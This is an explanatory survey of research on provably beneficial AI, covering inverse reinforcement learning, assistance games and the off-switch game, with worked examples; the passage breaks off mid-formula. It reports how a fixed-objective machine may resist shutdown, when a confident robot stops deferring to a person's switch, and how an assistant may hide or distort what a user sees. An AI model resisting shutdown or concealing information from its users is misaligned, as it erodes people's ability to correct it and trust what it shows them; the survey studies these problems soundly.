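# Preference Learning and Models of Human Behaviour for Provably Beneficial AI

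## What the research programme proposes, and the concepts it uses

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that aims to build machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. In the mathematical part of the work, researchers model a person and a machine, and try to prove that the machine leaves the person better off, or at least no worse off. A machine cannot observe what a person wants and has to infer it from what the person does. Every proof therefore needs an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, which researchers borrow from psychology and economics.

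### The problem of the fixed objective

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described the worry that motivates the programme. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also considered a machine trained on war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was warning about a wrong purpose combined with people's inability to step in quickly enough. The later programme works on both problems, through machines that learn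 the purpose and machines that let people intervene.

The usual illustration from myth is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In a textbook example from AI, a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The strategy that earns the most reward is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces such failures to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way, minimising costs or maximising utilities. Russell objects that the field took a definition of intelligence that makes sense for humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines, which are not. He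 expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, since both help with almost any objective. His present-day example is social media algorithms that maximise clicks and, he argues, learn to make users more predictable. He says more cautiously that this "may be contributing" to polarisation.

### Russell's three principles

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes an alternative based on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine does not initially know what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell intends the principles as guidance for people who design AI systems, not as rules to be coded into the systems.

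"Preferences" and "behaviour" have broader meanings here than in ordinary speech. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences as rankings of lotteries over complete futures, so they cover everything a person might care about, including how to trade off risks. Behaviour includes choices, commands and requests, as well as inaction, the objects people make and the social structures they build. This breadth is useful because it lets almost anything count as evidence of preferences, but it also makes the third principle hard to test until someone specifies how a particular kind of behaviour depends on preferences.

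The technical idea came well before the principles. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions that would make a given way of behaving optimal, and derived three algorithms for picking one. They proposed using IRL to learn a skill from an expert and to work out what a natural system is optimising. In 2016 Russell and colleagues founded CHAI, and that year members of the group published the first version of the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, says the centre aims to reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems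 over which people keep control.

Russell's early slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous", and warn that an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm should not rely on people behaving optimally.

### What "provably beneficial" claims

In "provably beneficial AI", the proof is a theorem about a mathematical model of a person and a machine, not a guarantee about a product, and it holds only under the model's assumptions. As Russell states the basic result, a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the person, given certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the machine's initial beliefs. The support is the set of reward functions to which the machine initially gives a probability above zero. If the person's true reward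 function is outside that set, no evidence can bring it in, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

"Non-negative" here means only that the person does not expect to lose by having the machine. The result also concerns a machine that *solves* the game, whereas a real system would approximate a solution. A critic can therefore accept the proof and still doubt that the machine will help anyone, either because people do not choose as the model assumes or because nobody can build the machine the proof requires. The CHAI report's own summary claims only that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

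This differs from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a particular chip design or program meets a written specification. Russell notes that such proofs are now routine for chips before production. Verification takes the specification as given, whereas Russell's worry is that nobody can write it down. A separate 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which Russell co-authored with many others, stays closer to verification. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification within that model. The two approaches could in principle work together, but neither kind of proof replaces the other. A theorem about assistance games does not show that a given piece of code implements the machine in the theorem, and a verified program can still behave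 badly if its specification is wrong.

### The basic concepts, in a kitchen

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a coffee-making robot as its running example, and the definitions here use the same example. Each morning the robot's owner picks a drink from a menu. The robot watches her choices and tries to give her what she likes.

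The *state* is whatever matters about the situation: the hour, how much milk is left, whether the owner has had a drink. The *actions* are the things the robot can do, such as making a latte, making a black coffee or waiting. A *transition* rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the chance of ending up in state s′ after action a in state s. A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and a *policy* is a rule that tells the robot what to do in every state. Put together with a starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, these form a Markov decision process (MDP). The best policy is the one with the largest expected total

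r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A robot can compute it by working backwards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the value of the best action available there. (Hadfield-Menell writes "utility" where most papers write "reward".)

All of that assumes that the robot knows the reward function. In Russell's setting it does not, so the owner's goal is a hidden part of the state. An MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state is called a partially observed MDP, or POMDP. The agent in a POMDP acts on a *belief*, a set of probabilities over what it cannot see. Here the belief might be 70 per cent that the owner wants the tastiest drink and 30 per cent that she wants a light one. IRL uses her choices to infer a belief, or a best guess, about her reward function.

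Under Hadfield-Menell's definitions, the robot can learn how the kitchen works from unlimited data, including how fast the milk runs out and how often the grinder jams, but it cannot learn the owner's goal from data alone. Her choice of black coffee on Tuesday could mean that she likes it, that she hates it and chose badly, or that she wanted to please a guest. To infer her goal from her choice, the robot needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Some papers call this rule a planner.

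The simplest behavioural model is perfect rationality, which assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Russell uses chess to show how this model fails. A player who loses from a position that was not already lost has at some point made a mistaken move that led to a forced loss. A machine that saw this move and assumed perfect play would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

### Noisily rational choice

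Most of the programme therefore uses a softer rule. A *noisily rational* person, also called Boltzmann-rational, chooses better options more often, though not always. If the options are the members of a set C, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how close the person comes to optimal choice. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. Only differences in reward count, so adding ten to every option changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

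In the kitchen example, suppose there are two drinks and two candidate goals. If the owner cares about taste, a latte is worth 2 to her and a black coffee 0. If she wants something light, the latte is worth 0 and the black coffee 1. β is 1, and the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.70 to the taste goal and 0.30 to the lightness goal. The owner chooses the black coffee.

Under the taste goal the chance of that choice is exp(0) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.12. Under the lightness goal it is exp(1) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the chance of the observed choice and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

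| Candidate goal | Belief before | Chance of choosing black coffee | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.28 |
| Lightness | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.219 | 0.72 |

After one cup, the robot's belief in lightness has risen from 30 to 72 per cent, which changes what it should do. Before the choice, a latte had an expected reward of 0.70 × 2 = 1.40 and a black coffee 0.30. Afterwards the figures are about 0.55 and 0.72, so black coffee is now the better option. If the owner orders a latte the next day, the belief in lightness falls back to about 45 per cent.

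These numbers also illustrate a point of Russell's. If the robot could never learn more about the owner, its uncertainty would not affect its decisions. It could average the two goals, treat a latte as worth 1.40, and act as it would in the standard model. But if her behaviour can provide evidence about her goals, averaging is a mistake. A robot that ignores her first choice expects 1.40 from the next cup it makes, while one that watches the choice and then decides expects about 1.45. The gain is small here, but it is the source of the caution that Russell wants from machines, because it gives the robot a reason to leave room for learning about the person.

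How much the belief moves depends heavily on β, which the robot also cannot observe. The same black coffee would raise the belief in lightness to only 37 per cent with β at 0.2, but to above 99 per cent with β at 3. A robot that overestimates its owner's consistency will therefore draw firm conclusions from an accidental choice.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) traces the noisily rational choice rule through psychology, economics (where Luce used a version in 1959) and AI, and adds its own justification. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best reward available, the noisily rational rule is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions to what we know. A larger margin corresponds to a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the rule when we know nothing else about how people err,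 but a weaker one when we know more. Under the formula, mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose, but a chess player may make the worst possible move because he cannot see how bad it is.

The rule also cannot help a robot that is considering the wrong goals. In one of Hadfield-Menell's examples, the owner likes rich drinks but keeps to a weekly calorie budget, so on some days she orders something lighter. The robot does not account for the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes, "corrects" them, and eventually serves only high-calorie drinks.

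### Reward-rational choice

So far the owner has picked from a menu, but people also demonstrate, correct, instruct, complain and switch the robot off. The main proposal of Jeon and colleagues is that a robot can interpret all of these with the same formula, once its designer has specified which options the person was choosing from and what each option would mean for the robot's own behaviour. The designer specifies the second with a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory (a full course of robot behaviour) or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The robot then uses r(ψ(c)) in place of r(c) in the choice rule, because a reward function scores trajectories and cannot directly score a sentence or the act of pressing a switch.

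In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, and each option stands for itself. A demonstration works the same way except that the options are implicit. The robot treats the person as having chosen this trajectory over every other one they could have shown, which makes a demonstration more informative than a comparison. In a small grid-world example, a robot has to reach a goal without dirtying a rug. If the person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. It learns about both from a demonstration, since many of the paths the person did not take never reach the goal.

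A written objective can also be treated as a choice, though less obviously. The options are all the objectives the designer might have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it produces in the environment where the designer tested it. On this reading, the objective is good evidence about what the designer wanted in that environment. Many other reward functions would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot should stay uncertain about what the designer wants in environments where those functions would produce different behaviour.

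A robot can learn about a person's preferences even from a single press of its off button, because the person could have done nothing instead. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing the button corresponds to the trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still. The press is therefore a comparison between the two, from which the robot learns that whatever it was about to do was probably worse than stopping.

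The same two questions can correct an overly literal reading of an instruction. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and the formula accounts for that unused instruction. Earlier experiments found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues ground a punishment in the trajectory the person expected. A carpet that nobody has stepped on can also count as a choice made by the people who walked around it.

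Because every kind of behaviour now yields a probability of the same form, a robot can multiply the probabilities together, provided the observations are independent given the reward function. It can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

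One formula can describe so many kinds of behaviour partly because it has a free parameter and lets the modeller pick both the options and their meaning. Its breadth is not evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge two risks. The robot never observes an implicit set of options and may get it wrong, and if its model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The second risk undercuts the case for learning preferences, and how often it occurs is an empirical question.

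### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theorems show what follows if their assumptions hold, but they can't establish whether real people fit those assumptions. Theorems on assistance games establish when a machine that has to learn the goal will help, and those on the off-switch establish when a machine that is uncertain about the goal will accept being stopped. Others concern whether even unlimited data on a person's behaviour would reveal what that person wants.

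Simulations can show whether a method still works when a problem can't be solved exactly, and how badly it fails when a programmer deliberately breaks an assumption. But simulated people usually follow the noisily rational formula, so a success provides little evidence about humans. Getting that evidence requires laboratory studies, which can measure how people depart from the formula and whether the departures are random or systematic. Experiments with working assistants then test the combined system, measuring whether a user gets more done, or gets what she wanted, when a machine is guessing at her goal.

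Language models trained on human judgements are the largest case of preference learning in use. Observing them can reveal failures that nobody thought to include in a formal model, but their makers did not build them to satisfy the theorems, so their behaviour neither confirms nor refutes the theorems. No experiment could settle whether a machine that gave people exactly what they prefer would be doing the right thing, so that question is left to philosophical argument.

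## Theorems on assistance games, where only the person knows the goal

The simplest use of IRL is to have a robot watch its owner, infer her reward function and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in this plan. The first is that the robot adopts her reward function as its own, so if it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it learns to want coffee itself instead of learning to bring her some. Designers can fix this by making her reward the robot's permanent objective and leaving the robot to find out what it is. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were learning from her. Making a quick cup of coffee is a bad way to teach someone to make it. The owner could teach the robot better by explaining the steps and showing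 it where the spare supplies are, and the robot could ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the two as partners in a cooperative game.

### The formal game

An assistance game, which the 2016 paper calls a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, has these elements:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see
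- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the chance of moving to state s′ after both have acted in state s
- Θ, the set of possible goals, each of them a parameter θ that stays the same throughout the game
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀, the probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know
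- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ. In each round, the person and the robot both see the current state, act, and observe each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward. The game has only one person because several people with conflicting goals would not share a single θ.

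Teaching and learning emerge in the solutions to an assistance game, although they are not part of its definition, because the robot can score well only by finding out about θ, and the person scores better if it does. In an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal MDP, a robot also helps someone whose goal it cannot see, but the model treats her as part of the environment. Her actions give the robot clues about her goal, but she never chooses an action because of what the robot would learn from it.

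Russell's claim that such a machine has non-negative value follows almost immediately if the robot has the option of doing nothing, and doing nothing is as good as not being there. One available pair of policies then has the person act alone while the robot does nothing, so the best pair must do at least as well. But the best pair is the one that does best on average over P₀, and it can still serve the person badly if P₀ gives little weight to her actual goal.

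### Why a belief is all the robot has to remember

Two agents who share a reward but see different things face a decentralised POMDP. These problems are hard because each agent has to reason about what the other may have seen and what it will do as a result. General algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

An assistance game is easier because both players see every state and action. The only private information is the goal θ, which the person learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a technique from control theory that introduces an imaginary coordinator, who sees every state and action but not θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule such as "if you want a sandwich, take bread; if you want soup, take tomatoes". The person applies the rule to her goal, and the coordinator sees what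 she does and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

The coordinator is a single agent facing an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward, so solving the POMDP also finds the best pair. In a general two-agent problem, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's private history, which gets longer every round.

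An agent in a POMDP can act optimally using only its current belief, without remembering the history that produced it. Here the state is visible, so the robot's belief is only about θ, and the robot can compute it from public information. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and that belief. The person has to track the robot's belief too, because her next action is partly meant to change it.

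Even with this saving, the problem remains large because the coordinator chooses among rules, and with |Aᴴ| actions and |Θ| goals there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| of them. With three actions per player and six goals, there are 729 rules for the person and 2,187 joint choices in every round.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A person and a robot make office supplies. She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

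If the person acts as an expert in isolation, she makes two paperclips whenever θ is above ½ and two staples whenever it is below. If the robot sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is between ½ and 1, with an average of ¾. It expects a value of 67.5 from 90 paperclips and 50 from a mixed batch, so it makes the paperclips. Together they make 92 of whichever item she prefers, for an expected total of 92 × ¾ = 69.

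Now suppose θ is 0.49. The expert makes two staples and earns 1.02, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is 46.92. If she had made one of each, she would have earned 1.00, but the robot would have concluded that she was close to indifferent and made 50 of each, bringing the total to 51. She would have earned 0.02 less on her own turn, but the robot's turn would have added about four more.

She should make one of each whenever the resulting value, 51, exceeds the value of 92 of her favourite item. For paperclips, that means 92θ < 51, so θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92, or about 0.446. If she makes one of each whenever θ is in that range, the expected total rises to 6373/92, or about 69.27.

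| What the person does | Range of θ in which she makes one of each | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as an expert in isolation | ½ only | 69.00 |
| Teaches as well as possible | 41/92 to 51/92 | 69.27 |
| Teaches over too wide a range | ⅓ to ⅔ | 68.11 |
| Need not teach, because the robot knows θ | ½ only | 69.28 |

Teaching by the person recovers nearly all the value lost because the robot doesn't know her preferences, but too much teaching is worse than none. The robot also has to recognize when she is teaching. If she chooses one of each item, it must read that as a message about her preferences, not as a sign that she wants exactly one of each.

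The gain is under half a per cent, and from the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove only that, in some games, a person whose partner is running IRL does best by not giving the expert demonstrations that IRL assumes. They looked for a larger effect by simulating a person who steered a robot around a grid for half the time, after which the robot acted alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. A demonstrator who took account of the robot's learning visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had less regret after these instructive demonstrations, whether the rewards depended on three features or ten. The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. It learned nothing if it expected pure noise, and if it expected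 perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

### Learning while helping

In the paperclips game, the robot can learn nothing more once the person has finished, so it acts on the average θ under its belief. Many systems that learn from people also fit a reward function first and then optimise it.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues credit them with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites one reason from the same work: an assistant can focus on reducing the uncertainty that affects its decisions. In the paperclips game, a robot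 that knew θ would make 90 paperclips for any value above 5/9, so an assistant doesn't need to learn whether θ is 0.7 or 0.9. A system that tried to estimate θ accurately everywhere would spend effort distinguishing the two.

While a robot is learning what a person wants, it can start on work that every possible goal requires. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. The robot begins with the meat, which both dishes need, and watches her. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would only delay the meal if she were cooking alone, but both sandwich ingredients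 also go into the soup, so preparing either one would not show the robot which dish she wants. Because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, the robot infers that she wants a sandwich and starts on the bread. In simulations, the best pair of policies always produced the right dish, while a robot that used IRL, paired with a person who ignored its need to learn, failed up to half the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a learned model of human judgements, does little to encourage this sort of behaviour. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales assistance games up to a working assistant, argues that rewarding single, highly rated replies discourages a chatbot from asking what the user meant.

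### When a helpful machine hides information

So far both players have seen the whole state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of it, and asked whether an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly would ever keep information from her. They define interference as taking an action that gives her a less informative signal than another action with the same effect on the world and the reward. One signal is less informative than another if she could have produced it herself from the other by removing detail or adding noise.

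Often the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the person observes. Suppose it tries to install software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. If the person runs her experiment, she gains 1 when the software is there and loses 2 when it is not. Without a log she expects to lose 0.5 by running it, so she doesn't run it and gets nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and expects to gain 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

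An assistant that knows something the person does not may have to hide information from her in order to help her. In one example, the person asks for a list of available software versions and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, and it cannot tell her. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. She and the assistant need no prior agreement for this to work, because any version left on the list will run.

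This is consistent with the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, as Emmons and colleagues show by considering the assistant's whole policy. If the person knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shortened list which versions work, which she could not learn from the full list. When interference is judged by the whole policy, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere. The idea of the proof is that if an optimal assistant blurs what she sees, it could instead show her the clearer signal and she could blur it herself.

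The assistant may also interfere with what she sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing, while the assistant needs to know whether she generally prefers machines with graphics processors. The assistant can't learn this from her choice if she sees both computers as they are, but it can if it makes one look like a graphics machine. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception", because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But most users would wrongly take the display at face value.

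Both motives disappear if the person and the machine can talk freely. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since talking takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

The last motive for withholding information comes from human error. Talking does not remove it, because it arises even when neither player has private information. Suppose a noisily rational person has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal chance. A short summary tells her only which setting is better, so she values that setting at its average of 4, while the full manual gives her the exact values. With β at 1, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because under the formula she often chooses the worse setting when the gap is only 1. The manual's length plays no part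 in this calculation, although the paper's intuitive explanation is that people misread long manuals. Experiments would be needed to tell whether real people do better with the summary.

### Finding good strategies in reasonable time

Malik and colleagues removed the need to search the coordinator's exponentially long list of rules. During planning, an algorithm already has the robot's planned response to each action the person might take. Since the person knows θ and sees the state, the algorithm can calculate the value of each of her actions directly and keep only the best one. It then has to search only the robot's |Aᴿ| actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the answer is still optimal.

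In the cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in about a third of a second. The same change also allows for a person who makes mistakes, because the algorithm can replace "she takes the best action" with any rule that turns the values of her actions into probabilities, including the noisily rational one. She must still value each action by what the robot will do next, so the model assumes she understands the robot even when she chooses badly.

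Planning over beliefs remains too slow for a robot that must respond at once, and two papers from July 2026 approach this from opposite ends. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. They start with a limit on what IRL can infer from one action. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and a column of two blocks already stands. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either place will do, and IRL assumes that she picks at random. A block at the side is therefore only twice as likely under the wide goal. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, its belief afterwards is at most

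2b / (1 + b),

however rational it takes her to be. When b is below ⅓ this stays below ½. A robot that starts at 0.2 rises only to 0.33 after she places a block at the side, and puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. The tall shape results either way, and nothing she can do will get her the wide one.

The remedy is for the robot to imagine a person who anticipates how a somewhat noisy IRL robot would respond to her. With b at 0.2 and the imagined robot's β at 1, such a person who wanted the tall shape would score 1.76 on average by placing her block on top, and only 1.32 by placing it at the side, where the imagined robot might mistake her goal. So she would always place it on top. A robot that reasons this way takes a block at the side as proof that she wants the wide shape, and helps her finish it. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot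 corrigible because she can steer it to either goal from any starting belief, which is a separate matter from whether a machine will accept being switched off.

They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game whenever the game is "action-separable". This requires that each goal end up with its own signals and that sending a signal not lower the person's reward. The running time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The paperclips game is not action-separable, since it has infinitely many goals and only three actions. The signals also depend on the noise in the imagined robot. If that robot never made mistakes, a person who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer the top. As its noise shrinks, the real person must be closer to perfectly rational for the signal to stay clear.

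Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give up exact solutions but cover a much wider class of games. In each of T rounds, the person sees a goal θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion such pairs.

The search is manageable because it has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. An assistant's policy is a list of replies, one for each thing the person might do, and she can pick whichever entry suits her goal that day. A new entry helps less when the list already has good ones. Efficient algorithms for such problems can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning rules for both players under which the shortfall from that 63 per cent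 grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The person changes her way of signalling only rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her actions specify a new policy, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2), the best possible rate.

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks to zero, though this may take a long time. The T^(3/4) bound also contains a factor that depends on the number of actions. With five actions on each side, the factor is 25, so even ignoring logarithms and hidden constants, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 390,000 rounds. According to the paper, this dependence may be looser than necessary.

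They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which most researchers believe they are not. The proof turns a known hard problem into an assistance game. The problem is to choose k sets from a large collection so that together they cover as many items as possible. In the game, the items are the person's possible goals, the sets are the assistant's possible replies, and the person has k signals. The assistant can therefore use at most k different replies, so choosing the best replies is the same as choosing the best k sets. Working out what the signals should mean can thus be intractable even when both players want the same thing and the signals affect the reward only through the assistant's reply. This result concerns the worst case, and is consistent with the exact solutions that Lazarski and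 Fisac find for their special class.

### How far the assumptions hold

The original theorems assume that the two players share a prior, that the person knows θ, and that somebody has coordinated their policies. The 2026 papers drop some of these assumptions.

| | 2016 game | Lazarski and Fisac | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief about goals | Shared by both players | Shared by both players | Not needed |
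| The person's goal | Known to her, fixed | Known to her, fixed | Known to her, may change each round |
| How the players coordinate | In advance | By reasoning about each other | By learning over many rounds, each following a set algorithm |
| What the machine learns from | Her actions | Her actions | Her actions and the reward |

The shared prior matters because the person has to know what the robot already believes in order to teach it. In the block game, suppose the person thinks that an IRL robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.5 when the robot really gives it 0.2. She places a block at the side, expecting the robot's belief to rise to 0.67. It rises only to 0.33, and the robot builds the wrong shape. The reasoning robot of Lazarski and Fisac avoids this failure because its inference works from any starting belief between 0 and 1. The assistant of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues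 needs no prior, but only because it sees the reward after every round. In practice the designer would need a source for that reward. If it came from the user's ratings, the designer would again need a model of how ratings relate to what the user wants.

I expect real users to break the coordination assumption first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further, conceding that programming both players to follow a joint policy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

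## Theorems on when an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, which Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an assistance game, the robot also has a reason to accept being switched off, because the person reaching for the switch is evidence about her goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when this reason is enough to make the robot leave the switch alone.

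### The off-switch game

The robot is considering a single action, worth U to the person. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- *act* at once, bypassing her, which is worth U
- *wait*, telling her what it intends and letting her decide, which is worth U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off
- *switch itself off*, which is worth 0

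Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its value is U. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the average under the robot's belief. When Δ is positive, the robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a perfectly rational person, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids every harmful outcome and keeps all the good ones. Compared with the robot switching itself off, waiting adds the good outcomes and none of the harmful ones. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

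This is the value-of-information theorem in another setting. The robot learns from her decision whether U is positive or negative, without giving anything up. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good does slightly better by waiting. The argument requires her choice to depend on U. If the robot treated the switch as a random event independent of U, waiting would be worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

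Corollary 1 shows that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. Even then, waiting only ties with the best alternative, because the robot already knows what she will say. If there is any chance that she will choose wrongly, the robot does better by deciding for itself. A robot that is certain of U therefore has no reason to protect the switch, even when its belief about U is correct.

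### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she approves it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake:

10 · p(1 − e) − 10 · (1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot prefers waiting to acting only if e is at most 1 − p, the chance that acting would be a mistake. The robot therefore defers to the person only if she errs no more often than it would by acting.

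| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Wait, person never errs | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Wait, person errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Wait, person errs 10% of the time | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Highest error rate at which the robot still waits | 40% | 5% |

A person who errs a tenth of the time keeps control of a robot that is 60 per cent sure that its action is right, but loses control of one that is 95 per cent sure. She loses control only because the robot has become more confident, as a robot should normally do when it learns about her preferences.

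The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a noisily rational person, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value in the paper means more error. If the stakes are always 10 in either direction, a person who errs 10 per cent of the time has a β of about 0.22. The same person would err about 45 per cent of the time if the stakes were only 1.

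For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

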